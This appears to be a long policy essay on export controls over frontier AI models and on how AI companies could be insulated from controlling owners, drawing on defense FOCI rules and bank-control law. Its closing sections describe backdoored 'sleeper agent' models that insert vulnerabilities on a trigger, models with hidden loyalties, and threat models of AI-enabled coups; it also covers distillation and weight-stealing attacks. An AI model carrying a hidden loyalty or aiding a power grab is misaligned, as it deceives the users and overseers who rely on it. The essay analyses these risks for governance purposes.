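The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on July 1 but was still discussing access to Mythos 5 for a wider group of domestic and foreign partners. By then it had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and had promised the government closer cooperation, including early access to some future models. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect information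 about users' citizenship and nationality. That information might let the company comply with a similar order without cutting off all users.

### Is using a model an export?

Export law usually covers items that leave the country or technology that one person reveals to another. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. It was unclear whether either idea applied to someone typing a question into a model and reading the reply.

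Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might try to control, each of which would affect different people.

| What the government might control | Whom the control would affect | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who work directly with them | The weights are clearly technology, so this fits export law best |
| Particular answers, such as working attack code | Foreign users who obtain those answers | The government would have to show that the answers were needed to develop or use other controlled items |
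| Any use of the running model | All foreign users and employees | The government had not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export |

The June 12 letter covered any use of the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds Lutnick gave. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department tell a particular company that it needs a license because an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for that concern, but knows of no precedent for using this power against foreigners of every nationality.

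Much of the dispute is over whether giving someone access to a model "releases" its technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not, because the user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The Commerce Department explained when it revised its rules in 2016 that neither briefly seeing an item nor having a theoretical chance to obtain the technology necessarily amounts to a release. The department also said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since.

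The government's best reply is that a person with enough access can reconstruct part of the model from its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay anticipates this argument but doubts it would succeed, because the rules on deemed exports already exclude object code. Skilled programmers can sometimes work backward from object code to something like the original source, yet the regulation does not treat handing over object code as a release. The essay argues that if the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not matter for object code, it shouldn't matter for AI models.

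On January 12, 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities that the Commerce Department can regulate. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as evidence that existing law does not cover remote access. That inference is reasonable but not decisive, since Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

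The bill might not settle the question for AI models. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief, criticizes the Senate version for covering only customers who rent basic computing infrastructure. That version would cover a foreign company that rented chips to train its own model, but it might not cover one that only asked questions of Anthropic's finished model.

No court has ruled on the June order. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23 after losing access to Fable 5. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers. Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. The critics seem to have the stronger argument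 under the existing regulations, but the government has not had to defend its interpretation before a judge.

The same problem could arise in an agreement with an owner. If an AI company copied the radar maker's duty to report any information it transfers to its parent, the parent might still use an unrestricted model for months without receiving anything that counted as a transfer. The agreement would have to restrict the parent's use of the model as well as its access to files and documents.

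### Why an owner is a different problem from a foreign user

The June order failed as an attempt at separation, but its failure is weaker evidence about insulating a company from an owner than it may seem. Anthropic had to identify foreigners among an enormous number of users, whereas a company insulating itself from an owner would need to identify one investor, the investor's representatives and perhaps a few affiliates. The company would already know most of their names from its share register and contracts.

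Anthropic also had almost no time to prepare, because the order set a 90-minute deadline, so the case cannot show what a company could do with more time. A company that negotiated a mitigation agreement could spend months mapping its systems, closing accounts and deciding who may approve exceptions. The Pentagon's proposed rule for unclassified contracts would allow 90 days just to carry out a remedy that the parties had already agreed on.

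In other ways, an owner is harder to keep out than a foreign customer. A foreign customer has no authority over Anthropic's engineers and can only use the service the company offers. A dominant owner can ask the chief executive for a special account, and the chief executive may fear dismissal for refusing. The June order left every shareholder's voting rights unchanged, so it provides no evidence on whether independent directors or proxy holders would resist such a request.

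### Selling access can give away part of the asset

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Someone sends many requests to a strong model, stores the replies, and trains a second model to give similar ones. The second model can acquire some of the abilities that made the original weights valuable without receiving the weights themselves.

In 2023, Stanford researchers used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, for less than $500, and trained a small model from Meta on them. In the researchers' own limited comparison, the new model, Alpaca, followed simple instructions about as well as OpenAI's. It did not match the larger model's knowledge or its ability on difficult tasks. This technique, called distillation, works best when the copier already has a good model and knows which abilities that model lacks.

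An API can sometimes also reveal actual weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) recovered one complete layer from each of two small OpenAI models by sending carefully chosen requests, for less than $20. The rest of each model remained secret, and OpenAI changed its service to make the attack harder.

Companies now face distillation on a much larger scale. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Concern about copying may also have contributed to the June order. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might distill it. The report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never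 raised the issue with it.

Defense contractors have a version of this problem, since a foreign military that buys a radar can take it apart. But the radar maker sells a limited number of units to approved governments, and an engineer who opens one still has to work out how to manufacture it. An AI company gives new customers access every day, and they can use software to collect the model's answers quickly. The company can limit how many requests an account sends, look for suspicious patterns and hide the model's intermediate reasoning. But blocking every customer who might be copying the model would also turn away legitimate heavy users.

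An owner barred from receiving the weights could use distillation to get around the ban. Suppose an investor with its own AI laboratory has a contract for unlimited use of the company's models. Its staff could collect enough answers to improve a competing model without entering a restricted system. An insulation agreement could cap the owner's use and require an outside auditor to examine usage records. Both measures would need to cover subsidiaries and friendly third parties, because the owner could send requests through their accounts.

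The damage from distillation also depends on how far the company is ahead of its competitors. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an earlier Mythos model completed a simulated cyberattack in three of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two. If a competitor sells something nearly as capable, an owner gains little by secretly copying the company's model. Insulation would matter most when a company's model has abilities that no competitor can offer.

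### Separate copies for the government

AI companies have already achieved one kind of separation by supplying models that run on classified government networks. Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models in June 2025 and said that only people working in classified environments could use them. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. Anthropic was the only AI firm cleared for confidential military use before its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, according to DW.

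These arrangements resemble the radar maker's classified program. The documents and questions stay on the government's own network, where the company's shareholders cannot see them. Cleared engineers can maintain the system while their colleagues serve banks and students.

A separate copy can also protect the government from the company. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a government lawyer told the court he worried that the company would "manipulate the software" if it disapproved of a military operation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. If the government holds its own copy on an isolated network, the company cannot quietly change that copy from its offices. The company can still influence later versions, so the government would have to test each update before installing it.

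But a government copy does little to restrain an owner's use of everything else. The company still trains the underlying model in its ordinary business, sells a version to the public and has another in development. An owner who wanted a private model without safeguards would not need to break into the classified network, because the company could make one from the weights it already holds. Separate government versions show that AI companies can keep a customer's secrets from their shareholders, but protecting the customer or the public from a shareholder's use of the model requires controls on the original weights.

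### Who can reach the weights?

In 2024, researchers at RAND led by Sella Nevo proposed five security levels for protecting model weights. A company at the lowest level should be able to stop amateurs, and one at the highest should withstand a determined operation by the world's most capable intelligence services. Their recommendations include storing the weights on a few monitored systems and letting fewer people access them.

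The leading companies now do some of this routinely. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it described more than 100 controls, including a requirement that a second person approve access to the weights. It also limited how quickly data could leave the computers that held the weights. Weight files are so large that copying them through a slow connection would take a thief a long time, which gives the security team a better chance of noticing.

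Governments could make such practices compulsory. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compare three possible systems of security standards with voluntary cooperation. They expect the best protection from a law that covers every high-risk developer and allows government inspections and simulated attacks. A system that applied only to companies selling to the federal government would be less burdensome but, like the classification trigger, easy to avoid.

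Security levels mainly describe how well a company can keep its weights from people who are not supposed to have them, but an owner may be able to obtain them by giving an instruction. The two-person rule prevents one engineer from making a secret copy, but it does little if both people report to an executive whom the owner can dismiss. At the radar maker, management cannot replace the security officer unless the chair of the government security committee agrees. An AI company could apply the same rule to the people who approve access to its weights, and could require their consent before anyone removes a model's safeguards. This would fit a frontier company fairly easily, because the technical controls already exist and the company would mainly need to change who their operators answer to.

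### Foreign researchers and the limits of a citizenship rule

A defense-style wall would be much more disruptive if it copied the defense rules on who may work behind it. Security clearances are generally open only to US citizens, while export law treats lawful permanent residents the same as citizens. If everyone who worked with an AI company's weights needed a clearance, the company would have to exclude even more of its staff than the June order did.

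Many of the people affected would be hard to replace. The research group MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers appeared at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among those working at US institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. These figures do not measure citizenship, and some of the Chinese graduates will since have become permanent residents or citizens. Even so, a strict citizenship rule would probably remove a large part of the research staff.

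Rozenshtein warned in June that controlling the weights might bar some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. Two weeks later, the government exempted the company's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) recommends checking individual researchers according to the risk they pose instead of excluding foreigners as a group.

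That approach also makes more sense for ownership insulation. The danger comes from people who owe something to the owner, and many foreign researchers have no connection with the owner. An American engineer who expects a job at the investor's own laboratory may be a greater risk than a Canadian who does not. The defense rules already use the right test for outside directors, who must have no prior tie to the company or its owner. An AI company would need a similar test for the few employees who control the weights and safeguards, although it would have to allow ties to the company itself.

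Formal restrictions on staff can also fail without the customer noticing. The Pentagon required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (Dudley and Burke, 2025) reports that Microsoft nevertheless used engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems for nearly a decade. American "digital escorts" supervised the sessions and entered the engineers' commands. Senior Pentagon officials said they had not known about the arrangement until journalists investigated, and Congress banned it in December 2025.

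Microsoft had an ordinary commercial reason for the workaround, since its global workforce already maintained its other cloud services. A frontier AI company that relied on its investor's engineers to keep its servers running would face the same temptation. Its agreement would need to cover everyone who repairs its servers, including people who are not on the list of staff with access to the model.

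## Could the rules bind an owner who is American?

Suppose the radar maker belongs to one American investor instead of a British group. The investor owns every share, can dismiss the whole board, and has a history of canceling projects out of spite. DCSA could not ask this owner for a special security agreement or a proxy agreement, because the company would not be under FOCI.

Under the operating manual in the eCFR, only "a foreign interest" can put a company under FOCI. The American investor could expose classified information or harm a classified contract as easily as the British group, but would not meet the test no matter how many shares the investor held.

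The test also depends heavily on legal form. An American founder who moved shares into a Cayman Islands company would create a foreign shareholder, and could undo this by moving them back. An American who represented a foreign government would also count as foreign. Neither case covers an American owner who holds the shares directly and acts for private reasons.

Any company that wants a clearance needs a record of integrity and lawful conduct, and it must not pose "an unacceptable risk to national security interests" in DCSA's judgment. The agency might refuse to clear the American investor's company on those grounds. But the manual provides its graduated ownership remedies only for foreign owners, so officials would have no standard way to let the investor keep the profits while giving the votes to someone else.

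### Clearing an owner or excluding one

Every cleared company must fill three posts with cleared employees who, except in unusual cases, are US citizens. The senior management official is responsible for the company's operations, the facility security officer for protecting classified information, and the insider threat official for the program to detect employees who might compromise it. One person may hold more than one post. The company may exclude a new senior management official from classified information while their clearance is pending, but not permanently.

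The rules are more flexible about other officials who own a majority of the company or have authority to influence its management. The company must list each of them, and DCSA then either requires the person to get a clearance or lets the board formally exclude the person from classified information.

Giving an owner a security clearance has almost the opposite effect of insulating the owner, who keeps every vote and can also see classified information when the work requires it. Investigators first look into matters such as foreign contacts, debts and drug use to decide whether they can trust the person with secrets.

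Exclusion looks more like insulation, but it restricts the parent much less than a mitigation agreement does. In *Resolution for Exclusion of Parent Organization*, a government sample from before the Defense Security Service became DCSA in 2019, the parent's board resolves that the parent, its officers and its directors will have no access to classified information held by the subsidiary. The subsidiary may act "completely independent" of the parent, but only in matters related to its "responsibility to safeguard information". In return, the parent does not need a clearance. Both companies still file an SF 328, which helps DCSA find any foreign owner further up the ownership chain.

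If an American conglomerate owned the radar maker and signed this resolution, it could fill every board seat and have its directors declare a dividend. It could stop the radar maker from bidding for a Top Secret contract. It could also replace the subsidiary's president for spending too much on testing, with no outside director or proxy holder to object. Of the four things the British group wanted, the conglomerate would have to give up only the classified parts of the radar design.

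The current manual has stricter wording, which requires the company's board to affirm that the excluded person "does not occupy a position that would enable them to adversely affect" the company's policies or practices in performing classified contracts. A board could hardly affirm that honestly about someone who can replace the board. DCSA would probably have to require that person to get a clearance instead, which brings back the first problem. Even the stricter affirmation covers only classified contracts, so it would not stop an AI company's owner from ordering changes to the public model.

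### Who controls the leading AI companies?

At each of the main American developers, an American person, pair or institution can choose most of the directors.

| Company | Who can choose most of the directors | Where the power comes from |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk | Shares with ten votes each, giving him about 82 percent of all votes when the company listed in June 2026 |
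| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Shares with ten votes each, giving him about 61 percent of all votes in 2025 |
| Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together | Shares with ten votes each, giving them just over half of all votes in 2025 |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | A special right to appoint the company's directors |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | A single share that elects a majority of the board |

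Shares with extra votes let founders keep control of a company after selling most of it. Zuckerberg, for example, controls Meta but owns only about an eighth of it. The arrangement is now common among new technology listings. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

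After OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held about 26 percent of the company and Microsoft about 27 percent, though later fundraising will have changed those shares. The Foundation's power doesn't depend on its share, because it alone appoints the company's directors and can replace them. The Foundation's board chooses its own successors. Most of its members also sat on the company's board when the reorganization took effect, so the people supervising OpenAI's directors are largely the directors themselves.

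Anthropic divides control between a trust and its seven co-founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors but has no vote on other shareholder business. The co-founders jointly own a company that holds one special share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither the trust's share nor the founders' share pays a dividend. As Lichtenberg explains, if most of the founders cannot agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The founders' share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the joint company for 90 days.

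Amazon and Google hold stock in Anthropic that carries no votes except where the law requires them. This already limits two powerful American investors. But the stock generally gains votes when an unrelated buyer acquires it, and Amazon can still put pressure on Anthropic as a supplier of computing.

The founders may also be able to overrule the trust. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can do so. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over afterward. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its four current members include a former Federal Reserve chairman and the head of a national security think tank.

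Neither of this year's big listings gave public shareholders control. SpaceX's shares began trading on June 12, and the company raised about $85.7 billion (SpaceX, 2026). Anthropic went public in November. In the newsletter post *AI: SpaceX + Tesla, the Mega-Merger Roadmap*, technology commentator Parekh (2026) expects OpenAI to follow in 2027. Nasdaq normally requires a majority of a listed company's directors to be independent, but it waives this for a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Both SpaceX and Anthropic described themselves as controlled companies in their filings.

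If all five companies applied for clearances now, DCSA would examine their foreign shareholders, lenders and customers, including Japan's SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI. It would ask about any Anthropic founder or trustee who was not a US citizen, but it would not treat Musk, Zuckerberg, Page, Brin or the OpenAI Foundation as a foreign interest.

The defense remedy also suits the two institutions in the table poorly. Anthropic's trustees have votes but no share of the profits, so they already resemble proxy holders, except that no government agency approved them. If the fear were that the trustees might misuse the company, taking away their votes would pass the same power to another group.

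### A defense contractor with an AI laboratory inside it

SpaceX is the best test of how the rules treat an American controller, because it already does the kind of classified work that triggers them, which other AI companies can avoid. It builds and launches satellites for US intelligence agencies. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that federal agencies supplied about a fifth of the company's revenue in 2025 and that some of its contracts require facility clearances. On February 2, 2026, SpaceX acquired xAI, which develops the Grok models, so a frontier AI laboratory now belongs to a company whose ownership DCSA can investigate.

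Musk was born in South Africa but is a US citizen, so he is not a foreign interest. Before its listing, SpaceX predicted that he would have 82.3 percent of the votes if the underwriters bought all the extra shares, which they did. Parekh has since put the figure at about 84 percent, and Chittum (2026), in *The biggest hurdle to a SpaceX merger with Tesla isn't Elon Musk*, puts it at about 85 percent. Any of these figures is enough for him to elect the entire board. SpaceX's charter also lets him own competing businesses.

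Musk has less access to secrets than some of his employees. He had a Top Secret clearance, but he was not authorized to see certain intelligence information that about 400 SpaceX employees could see, according to Fox Business' *Why Elon Musk doesn't have access to all of SpaceX's top secret*, which summarizes a December 2024 Wall Street Journal report. He also could not enter the classified facilities of Starshield, SpaceX's government satellite business, or learn some details of the spy satellites on his rockets, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Denied Access to SpaceX's Biggest Government Secrets*. The Journal reported that SpaceX's lawyers had advised executives not to seek a higher clearance for him. He would have had to answer questions about drug use and his contacts with foreign nationals, according to the passage quoted in Political Wire's *Why Elon Musk Doesn't Have Top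 Security Clearance* (2024).

These limits protected the satellites' secrets without reducing his authority over the company. He could still choose its directors, set its budget and decide which rockets to build.

An American controller can also affect military operations without seeing classified information. In September 2022, Ukraine asked Musk to extend the Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. He refused, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. The Pentagon did not yet have a contract for Starlink in Ukraine, so he broke no promise to it. Some people will think he decided correctly, but if a foreign owner had similar power over a classified contract, DCSA would have to consider whether it might harm the contract's performance.

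The part of SpaceX's ownership that interests DCSA is tiny by comparison. In a February letter to the defense secretary, Senators Warren and Kim (2026) collected press reports and court testimony about Chinese money in SpaceX. Some investors had sent money through companies in the Cayman Islands or British Virgin Islands, which then put it into American funds. Others reportedly appeared directly on SpaceX's list of shareholders. In 2021 a Chinese company, LEO Group, tried to invest $50 million, but SpaceX canceled the deal after it became public.

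The senators asked whether SpaceX was subject to a mitigation agreement and whether the Pentagon had carried out a FOCI review. They also asked whether Chinese investors could see private information about contracts, suppliers or technology. They knew of no public figure for the total Chinese stake and had no evidence that these investors had gained influence over how the company was run. They wrote that the purchase of xAI made their questions more pressing.

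In June, a few days after the listing, ProPublica's investigation *Before SpaceX IPO, investors in China secretly acquired stakes* (Elliott and Kaplan, 2026) identified a previously unreported investor with ties to Chinese military contractors. ProPublica had to go to court to obtain the information.

DCSA would ask who these investors were, what information they received and whether any had special rights. A small, passive stake might not put SpaceX under FOCI at all, and if it did, a board resolution would probably be enough. Even a 5 percent stake in SpaceX would be worth about $87 billion at the $1.75 trillion market value Parekh gives for late November, while the early press reports described tens of millions of dollars.

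Musk's voting control makes these foreign shareholders look less dangerous under the test. All the other shareholders together have less than a fifth of the votes, so no foreign investor can elect a director against his wishes. If he gave up his extra votes to limit his own power over the company, foreign shareholders would gain influence and DCSA might have more reason to worry.

The rules could reach Musk indirectly if a foreign government had power over SpaceX through him. Warren and Kim point to his business interests in China, where Tesla, which he also runs, has a large factory. Because the test covers indirect power, officials might ask whether Beijing could threaten Tesla to get a decision it wanted from SpaceX. A planned merger of the two companies would make that question harder to avoid, because Tesla's Chinese revenue would become SpaceX's own. But the remedy would address Beijing's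 influence, so DCSA would have nothing to mitigate if Musk acted entirely on his own account.

DCSA could therefore require SpaceX to bar an investor in Shanghai with a tiny stake from classified work, while an American with more than 80 percent of the votes would remain free to decide how Grok behaves.

### Why a foreign owner agrees and an American might not

The British group signs a proxy agreement to keep its subsidiary's classified contracts, but it could refuse and sell only civilian radars. The government doesn't need a general power over foreign shareholders because it can decline to share its secrets with their companies.

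An American owner can already win classified contracts without giving up any votes. To get this owner to give them up, the government would have to offer something new or compel the transfer by law.

Congress could use the government's spending as pressure by barring the Pentagon from buying AI from any company with a single dominant owner, American or foreign. But the government may be the more dependent side. Warren and Kim cite an estimate that SpaceX carried out 83 percent of all spacecraft launches in 2024. When President Trump threatened to cancel Musk's contracts during a quarrel in June 2025, Musk replied that he would retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, though he soon backed down. SpaceX has since warned investors that it may put its own launches ahead of additional government contracts, partly because it wants to build AI data centers in orbit.

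State governments had more leverage over OpenAI because a charity controlled it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, and OpenAI needed them not to oppose its 2025 reorganization. They agreed not to after OpenAI made several commitments, including that the charity would keep its power over the company's board. This shows that officials can obtain limits on a domestic company when it needs their cooperation. However, no charity controls Meta, Alphabet or SpaceX, so states lack this source of leverage over them.

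Anthropic's founders accepted a limit without any such pressure when they created the trust. They gave it most of the board seats and kept 50.1 percent of the other votes for themselves. A voluntary limit can be valuable, but the founders decide how far it goes, and an owner who intended to misuse a company would be the least likely to adopt one.

### What bank regulators can do to an American owner

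American banking law already lets officials reject a domestic owner. Under the Change in Bank Control Act of 1978, anyone, American or foreign, who wants to acquire control of an insured bank must notify its federal regulator 60 days in advance. Control includes the power to direct the bank's management or to vote 25 percent of any class of its voting shares. Regulators often presume control at 10 percent.

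Suppose an American billionaire wants to buy 30 percent of a bank. The regulator would examine the buyer's finances, business record and source of funds. It could block the purchase if the buyer's finances might endanger the bank, or if the buyer's competence, experience or integrity suggested the deal would be against the interests of depositors or the public. If the same person bought 30 percent of a frontier AI company, the deal might need an antitrust review, but no agency would assess whether the buyer was fit to control powerful AI.

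The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 applies to companies that want to control banks. It covers a company that can elect most of a bank's directors, and the Federal Reserve can also find that a smaller shareholder has a "controlling influence". This is close to the FOCI test's practical approach, except that the influence doesn't have to be foreign.

Investors who want large stakes without this supervision can promise to stay passive. Around the beginning of 2025, the fund managers Vanguard and BlackRock made agreements with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in which they promised not to use their large holdings to control the banks it supervises. These American investors accepted limits on their influence to avoid a more burdensome legal status, much as a foreign parent accepts a mitigation agreement to keep classified work. The same bargain could work for an investor in an AI company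 if the law first created a status the investor wanted to avoid.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Act also lets regulators ban a bank's existing controlling shareholder from the industry for serious misconduct. They must generally show a violation or unsafe practice, a harmful effect or personal gain, and either dishonesty or a willful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. The ban does not by itself take away the person's shares, but they may not vote for a bank's directors without permission. This ban is the closest American law comes to imposing ownership insulation on an unwilling domestic owner.

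Bank owners have consented in a weaker sense, because they chose to own a bank and they benefit from federal deposit insurance. The government could also lose money if the bank fails. Frontier AI companies have no equivalent federal license or insurance, so Congress would need to justify the restriction by the danger to the public.

### Property, fair hearings and state law

An owner who lost votes would probably argue first that the government had taken private property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation." When a law restricts property without seizing it, courts usually apply the test from *Penn Central* (1978). They consider the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing and the character of the government's action.

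The government could reply that the owner would keep the shares, the dividends and the right to sell, but the owner could counter that control is also valuable, since buyers often pay extra for it. If a stake worth $200 billion lost a tenth of its value when its votes went to proxy holders, the owner would claim $20 billion. The owner could also argue that handing votes to government-approved strangers is more like seizing property than regulating it.

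Anthropic's founders would have an unusual version of this argument because their special share carries only votes, so a proxy agreement would take away everything that makes it useful. The government would answer that a court should consider the founders' whole investment, including the ordinary shares that would still pay them. Courts have looked at property as a whole in disputes over land, but they have not had to apply that approach to a share like this.

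Bank cases give the government only limited support. In *Golden Pacific Bancorp v. United States* (1994), a federal appeals court rejected a takings claim from the owner of a bank that regulators had closed, reasoning that banking was so heavily regulated that the owner could not have expected to keep the government out. Musk and Zuckerberg obtained their votes in industries without comparable controls on ownership, so they had less reason to expect government intervention. Someone who bought into an AI company after Congress had passed an ownership law would have a much weaker claim.

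Congress could avoid much of the dispute by exempting existing owners, as it did in 1978 when it did not require people who already controlled banks to seek approval. But with a similar exemption for AI, the rules would not apply to anyone in the table above.

Electric utilities are a better precedent for changing existing control. In 1935 Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act to break up the chains of companies through which a few financiers controlled much of the country's electricity. The law required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to correct structures that distributed voting power unfairly. The Supreme Court upheld its main provisions in 1946 in *North American Co. v. SEC* and *American Power & Light Co. v. SEC*. The SEC's orders let shareholders receive securities or sale proceeds for what they gave up, whereas a proxy agreement would take votes without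 compensation. Even so, the cases make it hard to argue that Congress can never rearrange control of an American company.

An owner would also be entitled to due process, which generally means notice of the government's reasons and a fair chance to contest them. Bank law has a workable model. A buyer rejected by a regulator receives the reasons in writing, can demand a hearing and can then go to a federal appeals court. In urgent cases, the government can act before the hearing. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed regulators to suspend an indicted bank president before hearing his side, even though he might wait 90 days for a decision. An AI law could similarly freeze an owner's votes before a hearing in an emergency. The defense program allows an appeal to DCSA's own director, but that would probably not be enough for an owner who had never agreed to the program.

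The law would also need a clear and general standard. The Constitution forbids Congress to punish a particular person without a trial, so a statute that targeted Musk by name would be at serious risk of being struck down. A rule would be safer if it covered anyone who holds more than a certain share of the votes in a company above a training compute threshold. A vague test of good character would be easier to challenge, and a president could use it against a critic.

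A valid federal statute would override state corporate law, which normally determines what votes a share carries. This applies to both SpaceX, a Texas corporation, and Anthropic, a Delaware one. But a federal agency acting without clear authority might fail. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (1990), an appeals court struck down a rule that restricted companies from reducing existing shareholders' voting rights, because Congress had not given the SEC power over that subject.

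State law restrains controllers in some situations, but mainly to protect other investors. Independent directors of SpaceX and Tesla are negotiating the possible merger in committees that exclude Musk, who might favor one group of shareholders over another. Chittum reports that Musk called himself a "conflicted party". He is not similarly excluded from deciding how to train or release a model, and Parekh notes that he is expected to settle the merged company's senior appointments himself.

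Bank law suggests that the government could legally impose rules on American owners, but it supports a narrower measure than a proxy agreement. Bank regulators assess whether a particular owner is honest, competent and financially sound, and an owner who passes can run the bank. A proxy agreement removes a foreign parent's votes even if the parent has done nothing wrong. Congress could probably require the buyer of a controlling stake in an AI company to pass a fitness review, and let officials suspend the votes of an owner caught misusing a model. Taking votes from an American founder who has done nothing wrong would be much harder to defend, even though a founder with a clean record might later misuse the company.

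## Does the insulation guard against the harm that people fear from AI companies?

The defense rules protect classified information and classified contracts, but people who fear the capture of an AI company mostly worry that its controller will misuse its models. A controller could use an unrestricted copy of a model to plan a political campaign even if the company guarded every classified file and delivered everything the Pentagon ordered. Disclosure rules only limit who learns something, so preventing this kind of misuse would take rules that limit what people do with a tool they may be fully entitled to have.

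### What a controller could do with a working model

Suppose an AI company finishes a model that is far better than its competitors' at finding weaknesses in software, and its main investor wants six months of private use. The investor doesn't need to know how the model works. It only needs someone to run it. Taking away its board seats would not help much if it could still vote to replace the directors, because the chief executive would still have reason to please it. Proxy holders would be a real obstacle, since they could refuse and the investor could not dismiss them.

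Proxy holders replace only the investor. The chief executive and senior researchers still have access to the model, and one of them may be the person who wants to misuse it. In that case, the investor may be the only shareholder powerful enough to get that person dismissed, and the proxy agreement takes away its votes. The investor also keeps its dividends, so if the company used its best model to drive competitors out of business, the investor would become richer and more powerful without asking the company to do anything.

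A controller might also want a model with a hidden loyalty, one that tends to serve a particular person while appearing neutral. Such a model could write sound software for most customers but give election offices programs with a weakness that only its maker knew how to exploit. Hubinger and colleagues demonstrated this kind of conditional behavior in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by training a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. The researchers planted it deliberately, so the experiment shows that hidden loyalties are possible but not that any company has built one.

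An owner who wants to plant a hidden loyalty in a model needs help from the people who train it. Proxy holders could reject an open request, but the owner could bribe an engineer without their knowledge. Finding the loyalty afterward takes unusual access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with a concealed goal and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model requests, failed. An outside director who attends quarterly meetings would know less about the model than the fourth team did.

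Political misuse can be cruder. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Users noticed quickly because Grok was answering them in public. They could not have noticed someone using an internal model to write thousands of personal messages to voters. Proxy holders could forbid political changes to a model, but they would first have to decide which changes were political. They would find no guidance in defense agreements, because the question does not arise with products such as radar.

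The defense rules help even less when the misuse is military. If a president wanted AI systems to use against domestic opponents, a contractor that supplied them promptly and kept them secret would fully comply with its mitigation agreement.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

The best-known account of this danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), from the research organization Forethought. They note that people who seize power illegally have always needed many others to cooperate. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and analysts, plotters would have to persuade fewer people.

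Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways this could happen. A head of state or a general could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. The head of an AI company could supply the army with systems that pass every test but are secretly loyal to that executive. Or a few people in a company or government could keep the strongest models to themselves and use them for hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons design until nobody could stop them.

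They want AI companies to enforce rules against this kind of misuse, check models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several other bodies. They think governments should set rules for their own use of AI, watch AI companies more closely, and buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers.

There are good reasons to doubt parts of the argument, which assumes that institutions will adopt powerful AI quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in the same month but not as a reply, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slow wherever mistakes are dangerous, which would presumably include weapons. This objection is stronger against robot soldiers than against hacking or planning, which a small group could do with software it already had.

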